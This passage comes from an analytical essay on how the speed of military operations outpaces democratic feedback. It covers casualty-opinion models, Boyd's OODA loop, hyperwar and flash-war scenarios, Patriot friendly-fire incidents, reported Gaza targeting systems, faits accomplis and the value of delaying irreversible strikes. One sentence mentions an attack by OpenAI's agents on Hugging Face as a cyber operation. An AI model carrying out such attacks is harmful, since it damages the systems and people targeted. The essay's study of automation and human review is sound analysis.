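| Share of variation in support explained | 83% | 90% |

In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. A rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties might therefore reduce support by as much as a later rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Mueller explained this by arguing that people with misgivings abandon a war early, and the remaining supporters are harder to sway.

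Support also fell with the length of each war, so Mueller had to separate the effect of time from that of losses. The two wars helped him do this because Korea became intense within months, while American casualties in Vietnam mounted slowly. The two support curves looked quite different when he plotted them against time, but nearly matched when he plotted them against the logarithm of casualties. This is the best evidence in his article that opinion depends more on losses than on time, though it comes from only two wars.

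The equations have limits even if Mueller was right. The Vietnam equation gives support above 100% when there are fewer than 24 casualties, so it cannot describe the opening of a war or an operation in which few Americans die. It is also a poor predictor of how many casualties it takes for support to fall to a given level, because its typical error of three points of support corresponds to a difference of about 55% in casualties.

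The wording of a poll question can shift measured support for a war as much as a tenfold rise in losses. In December 1950, 39% of Americans said entering the Korean War had not been a mistake, while 55% said it had been right to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion". Mueller added a term of about 15 points to the equation for Korean War support to allow for this.

### What happens when losses come faster

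In Mueller's model, public support for a war depends only on the home country's total casualties so far. If casualties occur at a steady daily rate, a rate ten times higher brings support down to any given level in a tenth of the time, after the same number of casualties.

In the Vietnam equations, opposition equals support, at about 44% each, after roughly 86,000 casualties. The example below assumes that institutions then need a year to decide on a halt and enforce it, and that the public learns of casualties immediately.

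| | 100 casualties a day | 1,000 casualties a day |
|---|---|---|
| Days until opposition matches support | 860 | 86 |
| Casualties by then | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Days for decision and compliance | 365 | 365 |
| Casualties during those days | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| Days from start to halt | 1,225 | 451 |
| Casualties from start to halt | 122,500 | 451,000 |

The faster operation lasts little more than a third as long but causes nearly four times the casualties. All the additional casualties come after opinion has turned, because election schedules and parliamentary procedure do not speed up with the war. To keep the faster operation to 122,500 casualties, the institutions would have to stop it within about 37 days of opinion turning.

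The one-year delay is hypothetical. In 1954 the French needed only 39 days from the fall of Laniel's government to the Geneva terms, but on Algeria French institutions took years. With a delay of 39 days in both columns, the faster operation would cause about 39% more casualties than the slower one.

Heavier losses might force politicians to act sooner, but only weakly, because support falls with the logarithm of casualties. By the time of the halt, support would be about 41% in the slower operation and 33% in the faster one, a small difference for an extra 328,500 casualties.

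These totals also cover only the home country's forces, since Mueller counted only American casualties. In a 2007 Associated Press survey that Nyhan (2007) discusses, Americans' median guess for Iraqi deaths was 9,890, when estimates of civilian deaths alone exceeded 54,000. The political scientist Christopher Gelpi told the agency that correcting the mistake would probably have little effect on opinion. If so, an operation that mostly kills foreigners can go much faster without turning the public against it any sooner, especially if automation keeps the state's own soldiers out of danger.

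### Recent losses, local losses and shocks

Mueller's casualty total can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily over a war, including weariness. Scott Gartner and Gary Segura therefore went back to his data and added recent casualties. Their method, as described in Bahador and Walker's *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, compares casualties in the last 120 days with those in the 120 days before. Gartner and Segura's *War, casualties, and public opinion* reported in 1998 that recent casualties explained opinion better than the total did while losses were accelerating. When losses were falling, the total mattered more.

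If people react to the recent rate of loss, they will also react to the much higher monthly losses of an operation that runs ten times faster. Opposition could then form after fewer total losses than Mueller's equation predicts, and in less than a tenth of the time.

Iraq did not follow the pattern that Gartner and Segura had found. Bahador and Walker averaged 439 polls by month from March 2003 to December 2008 and found that total deaths explained the decline in support better than recent deaths did, whether losses were rising or falling. Monthly American deaths dropped from 126 in May 2007 to 23 that December, yet support for the war rose only from 34% to 37%.

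Support for the Iraq war also fell further per casualty than support for the Vietnam war. It first dropped below half in May 2004, at 49%, when 820 Americans had died. Mueller's Vietnam equation gives 50% support after about 35,000 casualties. That figure includes the wounded and missing, so it is not directly comparable with the Iraq death count, but Mueller wrote during the Iraq war that support had fallen far more quickly per casualty than in Korea or Vietnam. A government therefore cannot use his coefficient to predict how many losses the public will accept in a new war.

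People may also respond more to deaths near home. Gartner and Segura (2021) found that dividing casualties in Korea and Vietnam by date and by the soldiers' hometowns explained opinion better than the logarithm of the national total did. Studies of Iraq also found local effects on votes, though they were small. Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* reviews one study in which a large increase in a county's casualty rate (two standard deviations) lowered a Republican incumbent's vote share by almost one percentage point.

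Sidman and Norpoth (2012) present the most serious challenge to Mueller in *Fighting to win*. They pointed out that his 25 Korean polls covered only 20 months of a 39-month period. They added similar poll questions, adjusted for differences in wording, and used a statistical method to forecast support in the missing months from the months with polls. They also allowed for sudden shocks and for support in one month tending to resemble support in the month before. Unlike Mueller, they counted only deaths as casualties.

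In Korea, the shock was China's entry into the war in late 1950. The share of Americans who said the United States had not made a mistake by entering the war fell from 66% in August to 39% in December, a much steeper fall than casualties alone would have produced. When Sidman and Norpoth included the Chinese intervention in their model, it accounted for a drop of about 23 points, and the estimated effect of a tenfold rise in deaths went from −16 points to +2.

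Their numbers are too imprecise to support their conclusion that casualties had not mattered in Korea once one accounted for China's entry. The standard error on the last estimate is 14.5 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as Mueller's. Heavy losses and China's entry came at nearly the same time, and 27 monthly observations may be too few to separate their effects.

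Sidman and Norpoth's Vietnam result is more precise. After they controlled for the Tet Offensive, the surprise attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968, a tenfold rise in deaths lowered support by about 3.6 points. At that rate, lowering support by ten points would take about 640 times as many deaths, compared with about four times as many casualties on Mueller's estimate. Part of their series measures approval of how the president was handling the war, which is not quite the same as support for the war. If Sidman and Norpoth are right about Vietnam, an operation that takes losses ten times faster would speed up opposition very little, unless something happens that makes people see the whole war differently. The Korean polls show that such an event can turn opinion within a few months.

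### Expected success and party leaders

According to Sidman and Norpoth, China's entry changed the prospect of winning. In the few surveys they found from the Korean and Vietnam wars that asked about victory, the prospect of victory affected support for the war among people of all parties.

Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler made a related argument about the Iraq war, using surveys from around the 2004 presidential election. People's tolerance for casualties depended mainly on whether they expected the war to succeed. Their vote depended more on whether they thought starting the war had been right, and each judgement altered the effect of the other. So even a public that expects to win can punish a government for starting the war, but it has to wait for an election.

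These researchers also divided the Iraq war into three phases and measured casualties separately in each. Louis Klarevas objected in *Casualties and Polls*, a published exchange, that this division was artificial, since the news gave Americans running totals of the dead. Another difficulty is that belief in success may result from supporting the war, a possibility the political scientist Adam Berinsky raised in a draft quoted by Mystery Pollster (2005). Algeria also fits the theory poorly, because the French came to expect Algerian independence while their army was winning.

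If public support for a war depends on whether people expect it to succeed, faster operations could delay opposition. A force that hits thousands of targets in its first weeks can announce visible progress every day, but it may take much longer to learn whether the strikes achieved their purpose.

Berinsky doubted that most people weigh costs and benefits at all. His *Assuming the costs of war* (2007) used surveys from the Second World War and Iraq and found that support depended on whether political leaders agreed. Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* summarises the comparison. After Pearl Harbor, members of Congress from both parties backed the war, and the public stayed with them despite enormous losses. Over Iraq, Republican leaders strongly supported the war and Democratic leaders were divided, and their voters split in much the same way. In a separate 2005 survey,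 which Bahador and Walker describe, Berinsky found that information about casualties had little or no effect on support for the war.

Battlefield events still matter in this account, but mostly through the politicians who react to them. Those politicians do not have to wait for a particular number of deaths before taking a position. Where parties disagree before the first strike, many voters can take a side within days. But early opposition may not grow into a majority, because supporters of the governing party have no signal from their own leaders to change their minds. Where the parties agree, opposition may take years to develop, or may never develop.

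Foreign criticism can lead voters to oppose a war even when their own politicians say little against it. Many Democrats opposed the Iraq war before it began, although American leaders voiced little public opposition. According to research by Hayes and Guardino, described in Good Authority, some of these Democrats and some independents were responding to widely reported criticism from foreign leaders.

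### Rallies and very short wars

Support often rises when a war begins, which political scientists call a rally round the flag. Support for the Iraq war rose by up to 20 points in the last few months before the invasion. It then averaged 72% in March 2003 and 74% in April, although 139 Americans had died by the end of April. Bahador and Walker report that the rally then faded, with support falling to about 60% in the four months after major combat ended and to 49% by May 2004.

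The pace depends partly on what information is available. Early in a war, reporters have few independent sources and depend on officials, which gives the president great freedom to describe the war. Nieman Reports' *Reporting From Faraway Places* describes how this advantage shrinks as journalists find other sources and check the government's earlier claims, such as those about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

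A rally should therefore be weak or absent when opposition leaders object immediately, or when the public already distrusts the official account. An attack on the country makes a rally much more likely. MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War* quotes a New York Times Magazine article that cites Berinsky's work. According to the article, American support for war mostly followed domestic political conflict, but the attacks on Pearl Harbor and on 11 September also affected it. A government that starts a war by choice has no such attack to unite the parties behind it.

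Rallies are a serious problem for the assumption that the public turns against a war faster when losses mount faster. In the first two months of the Iraq war, support rose along with casualties, whereas Mueller's equation predicts that support falls as casualties rise. If the war had ended on its 38th day, in late April 2003, it would have ended in the month when support was highest. American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in the same number of days, by the Pentagon's count.

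Even without a rally, some parts of judging a war take time, however fast it is fought. Journalists have to establish what happened, and politicians have to decide whether to break with the government. People also need to see a trend, which is hard in a short war. Gartner and Segura's comparison of recent losses, for example, requires 240 days of fighting, though the public can notice a bad month sooner.

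Suppose, for illustration, that these things take at least 180 days. In the earlier example, the operation with 1,000 casualties a day would have caused 180,000 casualties by the time opposition matched support, and 545,000 by the halt. Above about 480 casualties a day, a higher rate would no longer make opinion turn sooner, so total casualties would rise in proportion to the daily rate. The true minimum is unknown, and after a shock like China's entry into the Korean War it may be only weeks. But Americans had already been at war for months by then, and they could see that their army was retreating.

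## Hyperwar and the military case for faster decisions

Armed forces want to speed up because they expect to lose to an enemy who decides faster than they do. If they are right, a country that slowed its operations so that voters could follow them would be taking a military risk. The size of that risk depends on the kind of fighting, especially on whether human review is what limits a force's speed.

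### Boyd's loop

The argument usually starts from the OODA loop of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel who died in 1997. In this cycle, a person observes a situation, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts. Boyd explained his ideas mostly in briefings, and Air University Press later published the slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

Boyd began with air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could lose and gain energy faster than its opponent so that the pilot could choose when to fight. He then extended the idea to all conflict, arguing that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's decision loop. Boyd expected this to confuse the adversary. The situation would change before the adversary could act on his picture of it, and he would start to overreact to some things and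 underreact to others.

This claim is about relative speed, so if both sides halve their decision times, neither gains an advantage. But the war speeds up for everyone else, including the parliaments that oversee it. Deciding faster is also just one way to get ahead. Boyd wanted to stretch out the adversary's time as well as compress one's own, for example by distorting what the adversary could observe. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, explains in his introduction that for Boyd, rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

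According to INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, people often drop these qualifications and reduce Boyd's work to the rule that "the shorter OODA loop always wins". *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes the loop as the basis of joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services.

### Hyperwar, the battlefield singularity and flash war

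John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who headed the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in 2017. The article describes wars fought by swarms of autonomous weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes Allen and Husain's definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, which makes responses nearly instantaneous.

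In hyperwar as Husain and Allen describe it, people give broad instructions while machines plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of individual decisions without further input. Husain and Allen expected both faster decisions and many more simultaneous actions. The increase in simultaneous actions may matter more for democratic feedback. A force that takes an hour over each strike but runs a thousand in parallel does as much damage before a parliament can react as a force that runs them one after another at 3.6 seconds each.

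In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) called for safer and more explainable AI while urging the United States to keep its competitive edge. Allen said at the same event that moving quickly through the loop should be critical to American strategy, according to a summary by NSI. Husain's company stood to gain if armed forces believed the forecast, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

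Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some officers and military academics in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) similarly anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, at which human minds could no longer keep up with the tempo of combat. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and keep ultimate authority.

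Kania described this thinking as early speculation and experiment rather than Chinese policy, and the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy at the time. Much of the excitement came from AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which prompted high-level military seminars. PLA researchers had also closely studied American programmes such as Deep Green, a mid-2000s project that aimed to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". The Chinese plans that some Americans cite as a reason to hurry are therefore partly a reaction to American plans.

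Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, warned of a danger to both sides in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He described a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that an accident escalates out of control. He compared this to the stock market, where trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt fighting in the same way.

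A flash war requires both speed and responses that escalate, as an invented example shows. Suppose two automated systems take turns responding, once a second, and each response is 50% stronger than the last. After 20 responses, or 20 seconds, the exchange is more than 3,000 times as violent as when it began. If officers took ten minutes over each response, the same escalation would take more than three hours, leaving time to telephone the other side. But if each response were 10% weaker than the last, the exchange would die down at either speed. In this example, the rule for responding causes the escalation, and the speed removes the chance to notice it and change the rule.

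Real forces also have to wait for missiles to arrive, and they run out of missiles. A flash war therefore seems most plausible in cyber operations, electronic warfare and air defence, and least plausible between armies on the ground.

Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, retells the nuclear case that most clearly shows the value of a pause. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who received the warning, to report an attack. He correctly judged it a false alarm, which he could do only because the system allowed him some minutes to doubt it.

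### Which parts of a strike software can shorten

A strike goes through roughly six steps. Software helps with all of them, but much more with the early ones.

| Step | What software can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searching images and signals for possible targets | Getting a satellite, drone or radar to look at the right place |
| Identify | Comparing the object with records and other sensors | Collecting missing intelligence, correcting old records |
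| Propose | Ranking targets and matching them with available weapons | Very little, once the data are there |
| Approve | Sending the file to the right person | Reading it, questioning it, taking legal advice |
| Strike | Planning routes and assigning aircraft | Flying, refuelling, rearming, bringing up munitions |
| Assess | Comparing images from before and after | Looking at the site again, finding out who died |

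Suppose that the first three steps take six hours by hand, approval takes 30 minutes, the strike two hours and the assessment four hours. The whole cycle lasts 12.5 hours. If software cuts the first three steps to six minutes, the cycle drops to 6.6 hours. Removing human approval as well saves only another half hour, or about 8% of what is left. (The figures are invented, and a force can strike its next target before it has assessed the last one.)

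The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits how fast a force can strike. The Maven Smart System can propose more targets in an hour than American forces struck on a typical day of the war with Iran. Suppose a force has enough aircraft and munitions for 400 strikes a day. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 160 hours between them, or 24 minutes for each target the force can strike. They don't need to review the thousands of other proposed targets that no aircraft is available to strike.

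A force whose strikes are limited by its supply of munitions can keep careful human review without losing speed. It would have to plan for mobile targets, which may disappear within minutes, and for the opening days of a war, when strikes come in a rush. Large numbers of cheap drones would allow more strikes and leave less time to review each one. But for fixed targets and scarce munitions, a commander who allows only seconds for approval has chosen to do so, and could allow more time by assigning more people to review.

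### Patriot and the defences that have only seconds

Missile defence is different because the time to decide depends on how soon the missile will hit. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, can select a target by radar, assess the threat and fire by itself, while a person watches and can intervene. The American Security Project uses it as an example of a system with a person "on the loop".

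The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator's hesitation therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

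An engineer told Hawley that the manufacturer had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, in a war where almost any error was tolerable. Patriot worked lower, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

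During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

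Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month of war, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights. Because there were only nine real missiles, however, two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistaken shootdowns had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2%. Whether automatic fire is acceptable depends heavily on how many real threats there are, and the people who set the mode have to guess that in advance.

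The second shootdown happened after commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

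A general later asked how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boyd had wanted events to move faster than the enemy could make sense of them, but the Patriot crews faced that problem themselves, partly because of their own equipment.

Investigators disagreed about where the fault lay. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He blamed naive trust in the system and poor preparation for supervising it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, likewise uses Patriot in a case study of how an organisation's policies can encourage people to rely too readily on a machine. By contrast, *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to flaws in how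 the military buys and develops software, which would mean the decisive mistakes were made years before the war.

These explanations can all be partly true. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that batteries shared too little information, and that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software. It recommended more operator control. A 2003 Army briefing went further, advising crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

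So the Army's own experts wanted to slow the system down, even though it had stopped every missile it needed to. This was feasible because Iraq fired so few missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design.

Such mistakes are still possible. Friendly fire brought down a jet over Kuwait in 2026 without killing anyone, and New Lines' *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* linked the incident to the debate over automated weapons. But a retired service member who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he could not see how it had happened, so the incident is weak evidence about automation.

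### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the reported problem was the number of targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in which unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Fortune (2024), which said it could not verify the claims. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints a passage in which one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

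The officers also said the army knew Lavender was only about 90% accurate. If that means nine in ten of the people it marked were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. Checking that a target was male would not have shown that the system had marked a man by mistake.

The same magazine, +972, had also reported on Habsora, or Gospel, software that found buildings to bomb, generating targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. A third system reportedly alerted the army when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

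The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and said its orders required analysts to examine each target independently. In a reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

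The two sides agree on more than it seems, since a database can hold scores and an army can order independent checks that its officers then rush through. They dispute how officers used the scores during the war. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file would help greatly to settle this, but outsiders do not have them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, concludes that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

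If the officers' account is right, the army had time for longer reviews. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which twenty officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in 39 days. The war had already lasted almost six months when Abraham's article appeared. Most people on the list were of low importance, according to the officers, so few cases can have been urgent. People decided how much checking was enough, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* also stresses that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

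### Whether the side that keeps human review loses

The competitive argument is that if only one side removes human review, that side will be faster and win, so both must remove it. Scharre fears the result, but in his interview with 80,000 Hours he describes the same pressure on each side to go faster to keep up with the other.

The argument works only if review is the step that delays the force. This is true for a ship with a missile seconds away, and may be true for cyber defence or for a drone whose operator has lost the radio link. It is mostly untrue for bombing fixed targets, where aircraft and munitions cause longer delays. Removing review there would save very little time and lead to more mistakes.

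Those mistakes also harm military performance. Patriot's errors killed allied aircrew and led commanders to take their launchers off ready status, which made the defence slower than a more careful system might have been. The scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat judgement as the scarce input in military AI. If machines make predictions easy to produce, a force gets more of them than its people can evaluate, and its advantage depends on the people who can do so. The F-18 case supports this view, because the software processed the false track quickly, but no one both doubted it and understood what the launchers would do next.

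Goldfarb and Lindsay's point is weaker where there is no time to use judgement during the engagement. Someone must still use it beforehand, when choosing the mode, the area and the kinds of target. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, emphasises that speed creates both the incentive to automate and the danger of doing so. A commander who fears a faster enemy may hand over more decisions to machines than he would like, which gives his opponent the same reason to automate.

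The opponent also may not abandon review. Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop, partly because its writers had said little about legal and ethical limits. But she also wrote that its commanders preferred to centralise decisions and distrusted subordinates, and that the ruling party might see AI as a threat to its authority. Such commanders might welcome software that lets them bypass their officers but refuse to let it act without their approval.

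Some of the evidence that machines can outfight people comes from games. These include AlphaGo's matches and a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program from the company Heron beat a human F-16 pilot. Such contests test how well a machine fights a known enemy. They leave out identifying the enemy, the step at which Patriot failed, and they cannot show whether a faster side would win a war or accidentally escalate it. Go also has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full.

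### What is in use and what is still a forecast

Armed forces already use automated defences that can fire within seconds under human supervision, and decision-support systems that propose targets in bulk for people to approve. In principle a person can stop either kind of system, though the Patriot and Gaza accounts suggest that people can have little control in practice. No country has fought a hyperwar as Allen and Husain defined it, which would need machines to handle most decisions across a whole campaign, including supply and planning.

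Chinese capabilities also lagged behind the predictions. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that the systems China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. That assessment is six years old, a long time in this field. Since then, cyber operations have probably come closest to the predictions, as in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

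Scharre's flash war is also still hypothetical. The Patriot shootdowns were accidents involving one side's automation, with no hostile system answering back.

### Fast strikes and slow wars

A force that wins every engagement may still not end the war sooner. Hammond summarises Boyd as teaching that "the enemy always has a vote" and must decide to end the conflict. Scharre thinks that even in automated wars, people will probably still have to suffer and die before political leaders agree to stop. In Algeria, France had the military advantage but still had to negotiate.

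The software that speeds up targeting also adds targets to the list. Without those additions, a faster campaign would do no extra damage. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's systems generated more targets in a day than human staff could produce in a year. An army that can always find another target has no obvious point at which to stop, so the war lasts until its enemy gives in or its own government orders it to stop.

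## What makes the results of an operation irreversible

A government that orders an operation to stop prevents further damage but may not be able to repair the damage already done. Results can be irreversible in three ways, and each sets a different deadline for democratic feedback.

Some acts, such as killing, do permanent harm that no later inquiry or government compensation can undo, so democratic feedback can prevent that harm only if it comes before the act.

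Other results become entrenched. A government can still reverse them, but doing so usually gets harder with time, and the deadline passes when voters will no longer accept what reversal requires. An army can leave occupied land after a month with few complications. After a generation it may leave behind settlers with farms and children, and local officials whom their neighbours regard as traitors. Dependence on software can grow in the same way. A ministry that replaces its analysts with an AI system could rehire them a year later, but after 15 years many will have retired, and few people will be left to train new ones.

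The public can also lose the power to order a reversal. Elections may stop, or the army may ignore the winners. The operation might still be easy to undo in practical terms, but nobody who wants to undo it can get an order carried out.

France reversed a position it had entrenched over 132 years when it left Algeria, but it could not bring back the people its forces had killed. It could leave because voters could still choose a government and enough soldiers still obeyed that government. Whether enough soldiers would obey was in doubt for a few days in April 1961, when four generals held Algiers.

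### Algiers in 1830

France had taken Algiers in three weeks, landing troops west of the city on 14 June 1830 and entering it on 5 July. King Charles X and his prime minister, Jules de Polignac, hoped that a victory would rescue their unpopular government, but elections in June and July returned a majority against them. Much of the voting took place before the news from Algiers reached Paris. On 26 July the king published ordinances that dissolved the new chamber and restricted the press. Parisians rose against him the next day, and he abdicated on 2 August, four weeks after the city fell.

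Few modern democracies could replace a government that fast, yet the army stayed in Algiers. The new king, Louis-Philippe, governed with liberals who had opposed the expedition. But the victory was very popular, and they withdrew only part of the force.

They had inherited no plan for the territory. According to Gheziel (2014), in *Trois réactions « algériennes » sur l’avenir de l’Algérie, 1830-1834*, the old government had firmly resolved on 20 July to keep Algiers, but Polignac was still unsure what to do with the country around it. His cabinet had considered returning it to the Ottoman Empire on certain conditions or dividing it among the European powers. Withdrawal would probably never be easier than it was that August.

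Giving up the colony soon became harder. General Bertrand Clauzel, who took command in September, joined others in a company that bought farmland and subsidised European settlers, and a land rush followed. During a second term in 1835 and 1836, he encouraged officers and officials to invest in land too. The people running the colony therefore stood to lose money if France withdrew.

France officially considered whether to leave Algeria. Two "Africa Commissions" sat between July 1833 and March 1834, while French decision-makers were debating Algeria's future, according to the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer (2021). The government appointed them, though members of both parliamentary chambers took part. In 1833 the commissioners wrote that the French had put people to death on mere suspicion, without trial, and had massacred others who were carrying safe conducts. They still recommended staying,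 arguing that France's honour and interests required it, and France annexed the occupied areas in the summer of 1834.

National honour was at stake mainly because France had already taken the city. One French critic of the period complained that his compatriots had treated the conquest as a point of honour, without counting the millions of francs or thousands of men it took, but even he would not advise abandoning it immediately.

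Algiers is weak evidence about democracy as such. Only about 100,000 wealthy men could vote in 1830, and the quarrel that brought down Charles X was about how he governed France. Nothing suggests the public wanted to leave Algiers, so faster feedback would not have ended the occupation. But the victory changed the choice politicians faced. Before June 1830, a deputy could oppose the expedition as a risky adventure, but by August he would have had to propose giving up something France had won.

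The invasion killed 415 French soldiers and probably more than 5,000 of their opponents. Estimates of Algerian deaths between 1830 and 1862 range from 500,000 to a million, most of them civilians. Almost all the permanent harm came after the few weeks when France could have left easily.

### Faits accomplis

A fait accompli is a gain made before others can respond, which leaves them to accept it or take on the burden of undoing it. The political scientist Dan Altman has collected data on how often states take territory this way. States can also gain territory through coercion, by threatening an opponent until it hands the territory over.

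Altman's 2017 study found that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018). Of these seizures, 82 had occurred since 1945, compared with two gains by coercion. His later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's announcement of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, while they now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war.

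Small seizures work because the defender would lose more by fighting to retake the territory than by giving it up. Suppose an island is worth 30 to its owner, and retaking it would mean losses of 50. The owner will probably protest and accept the seizure. It would have rejected a demand to hand the island over, because it loses nothing by refusing unless the threat is real. The attacker has to guess both numbers, and a wrong guess can start a war. Altman finds that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

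The comparison of 82 with two shows how territory changed hands, but it doesn't show that a fait accompli is more likely to succeed than a threat, because it leaves out the failures of each. Some threats may also have worked in private and left no record.

The people who gain from a seizure of territory may not be the ones it harms. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of the conquest attempts since 1945. They argue that states more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and they trace many attempts to career incentives within armed forces. An officer can be promoted for a bold seizure long before voters know the harm it will do them.

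Altman studies disputes between states, but a government can do something similar to its own parliament. Deputies who would have voted against sending troops may be unwilling to abandon them once they are fighting. Faster operations make this easier because more is complete by the time parliament debates them. The comparison fits invasions and bases better than air strikes, which hold no ground. After a bombing campaign, a parliament may have nothing to give back and be left with destruction to pay for and deaths it cannot reverse.

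### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delaying an irreversible act can have a value of its own, now known as quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, deals with the natural environment, where the standard example is land that someone can develop now or later but cannot restore.

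The same reasoning applies to a strike. Suppose a commander has found a building that is equally likely to be a weapons plant or an ordinary factory. Destroying a weapons plant is worth 100, destroying an ordinary factory with its workers inside is worth −60, and leaving the building alone is worth 0. In a month, new intelligence will show which it is. Assume for now that the building can do no harm before then.

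| | If it is a weapons plant | If it is an ordinary factory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it now | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Never destroy it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A commander who compares only the first two rows will strike, because 20 is more than 0. But waiting is worth 50, since it lets the commander destroy the weapons plant and spare the factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

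value of waiting = E[max(strike, leave)] − max(E[strike], E[leave])

E stands for the average over what the building might be. In the first term, the commander learns the truth and then chooses the better action, which gives an average of 50. In the second, the commander chooses on present knowledge, which gives 20. The difference, here 30, can never be negative and doesn't depend on the commander disliking risk.

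The formula leaves out what the enemy does in the meantime. Suppose a weapons plant would do 80 of its 100 units of harm during the month. Striking it afterwards would prevent only the remaining 20, so waiting is worth 10 on average (half of 20), less than the 20 from striking now. The commander should therefore not wait, even though striking now risks destroying an ordinary factory. If the plant would do 60 units of harm during the month instead, the two choices would be equal.

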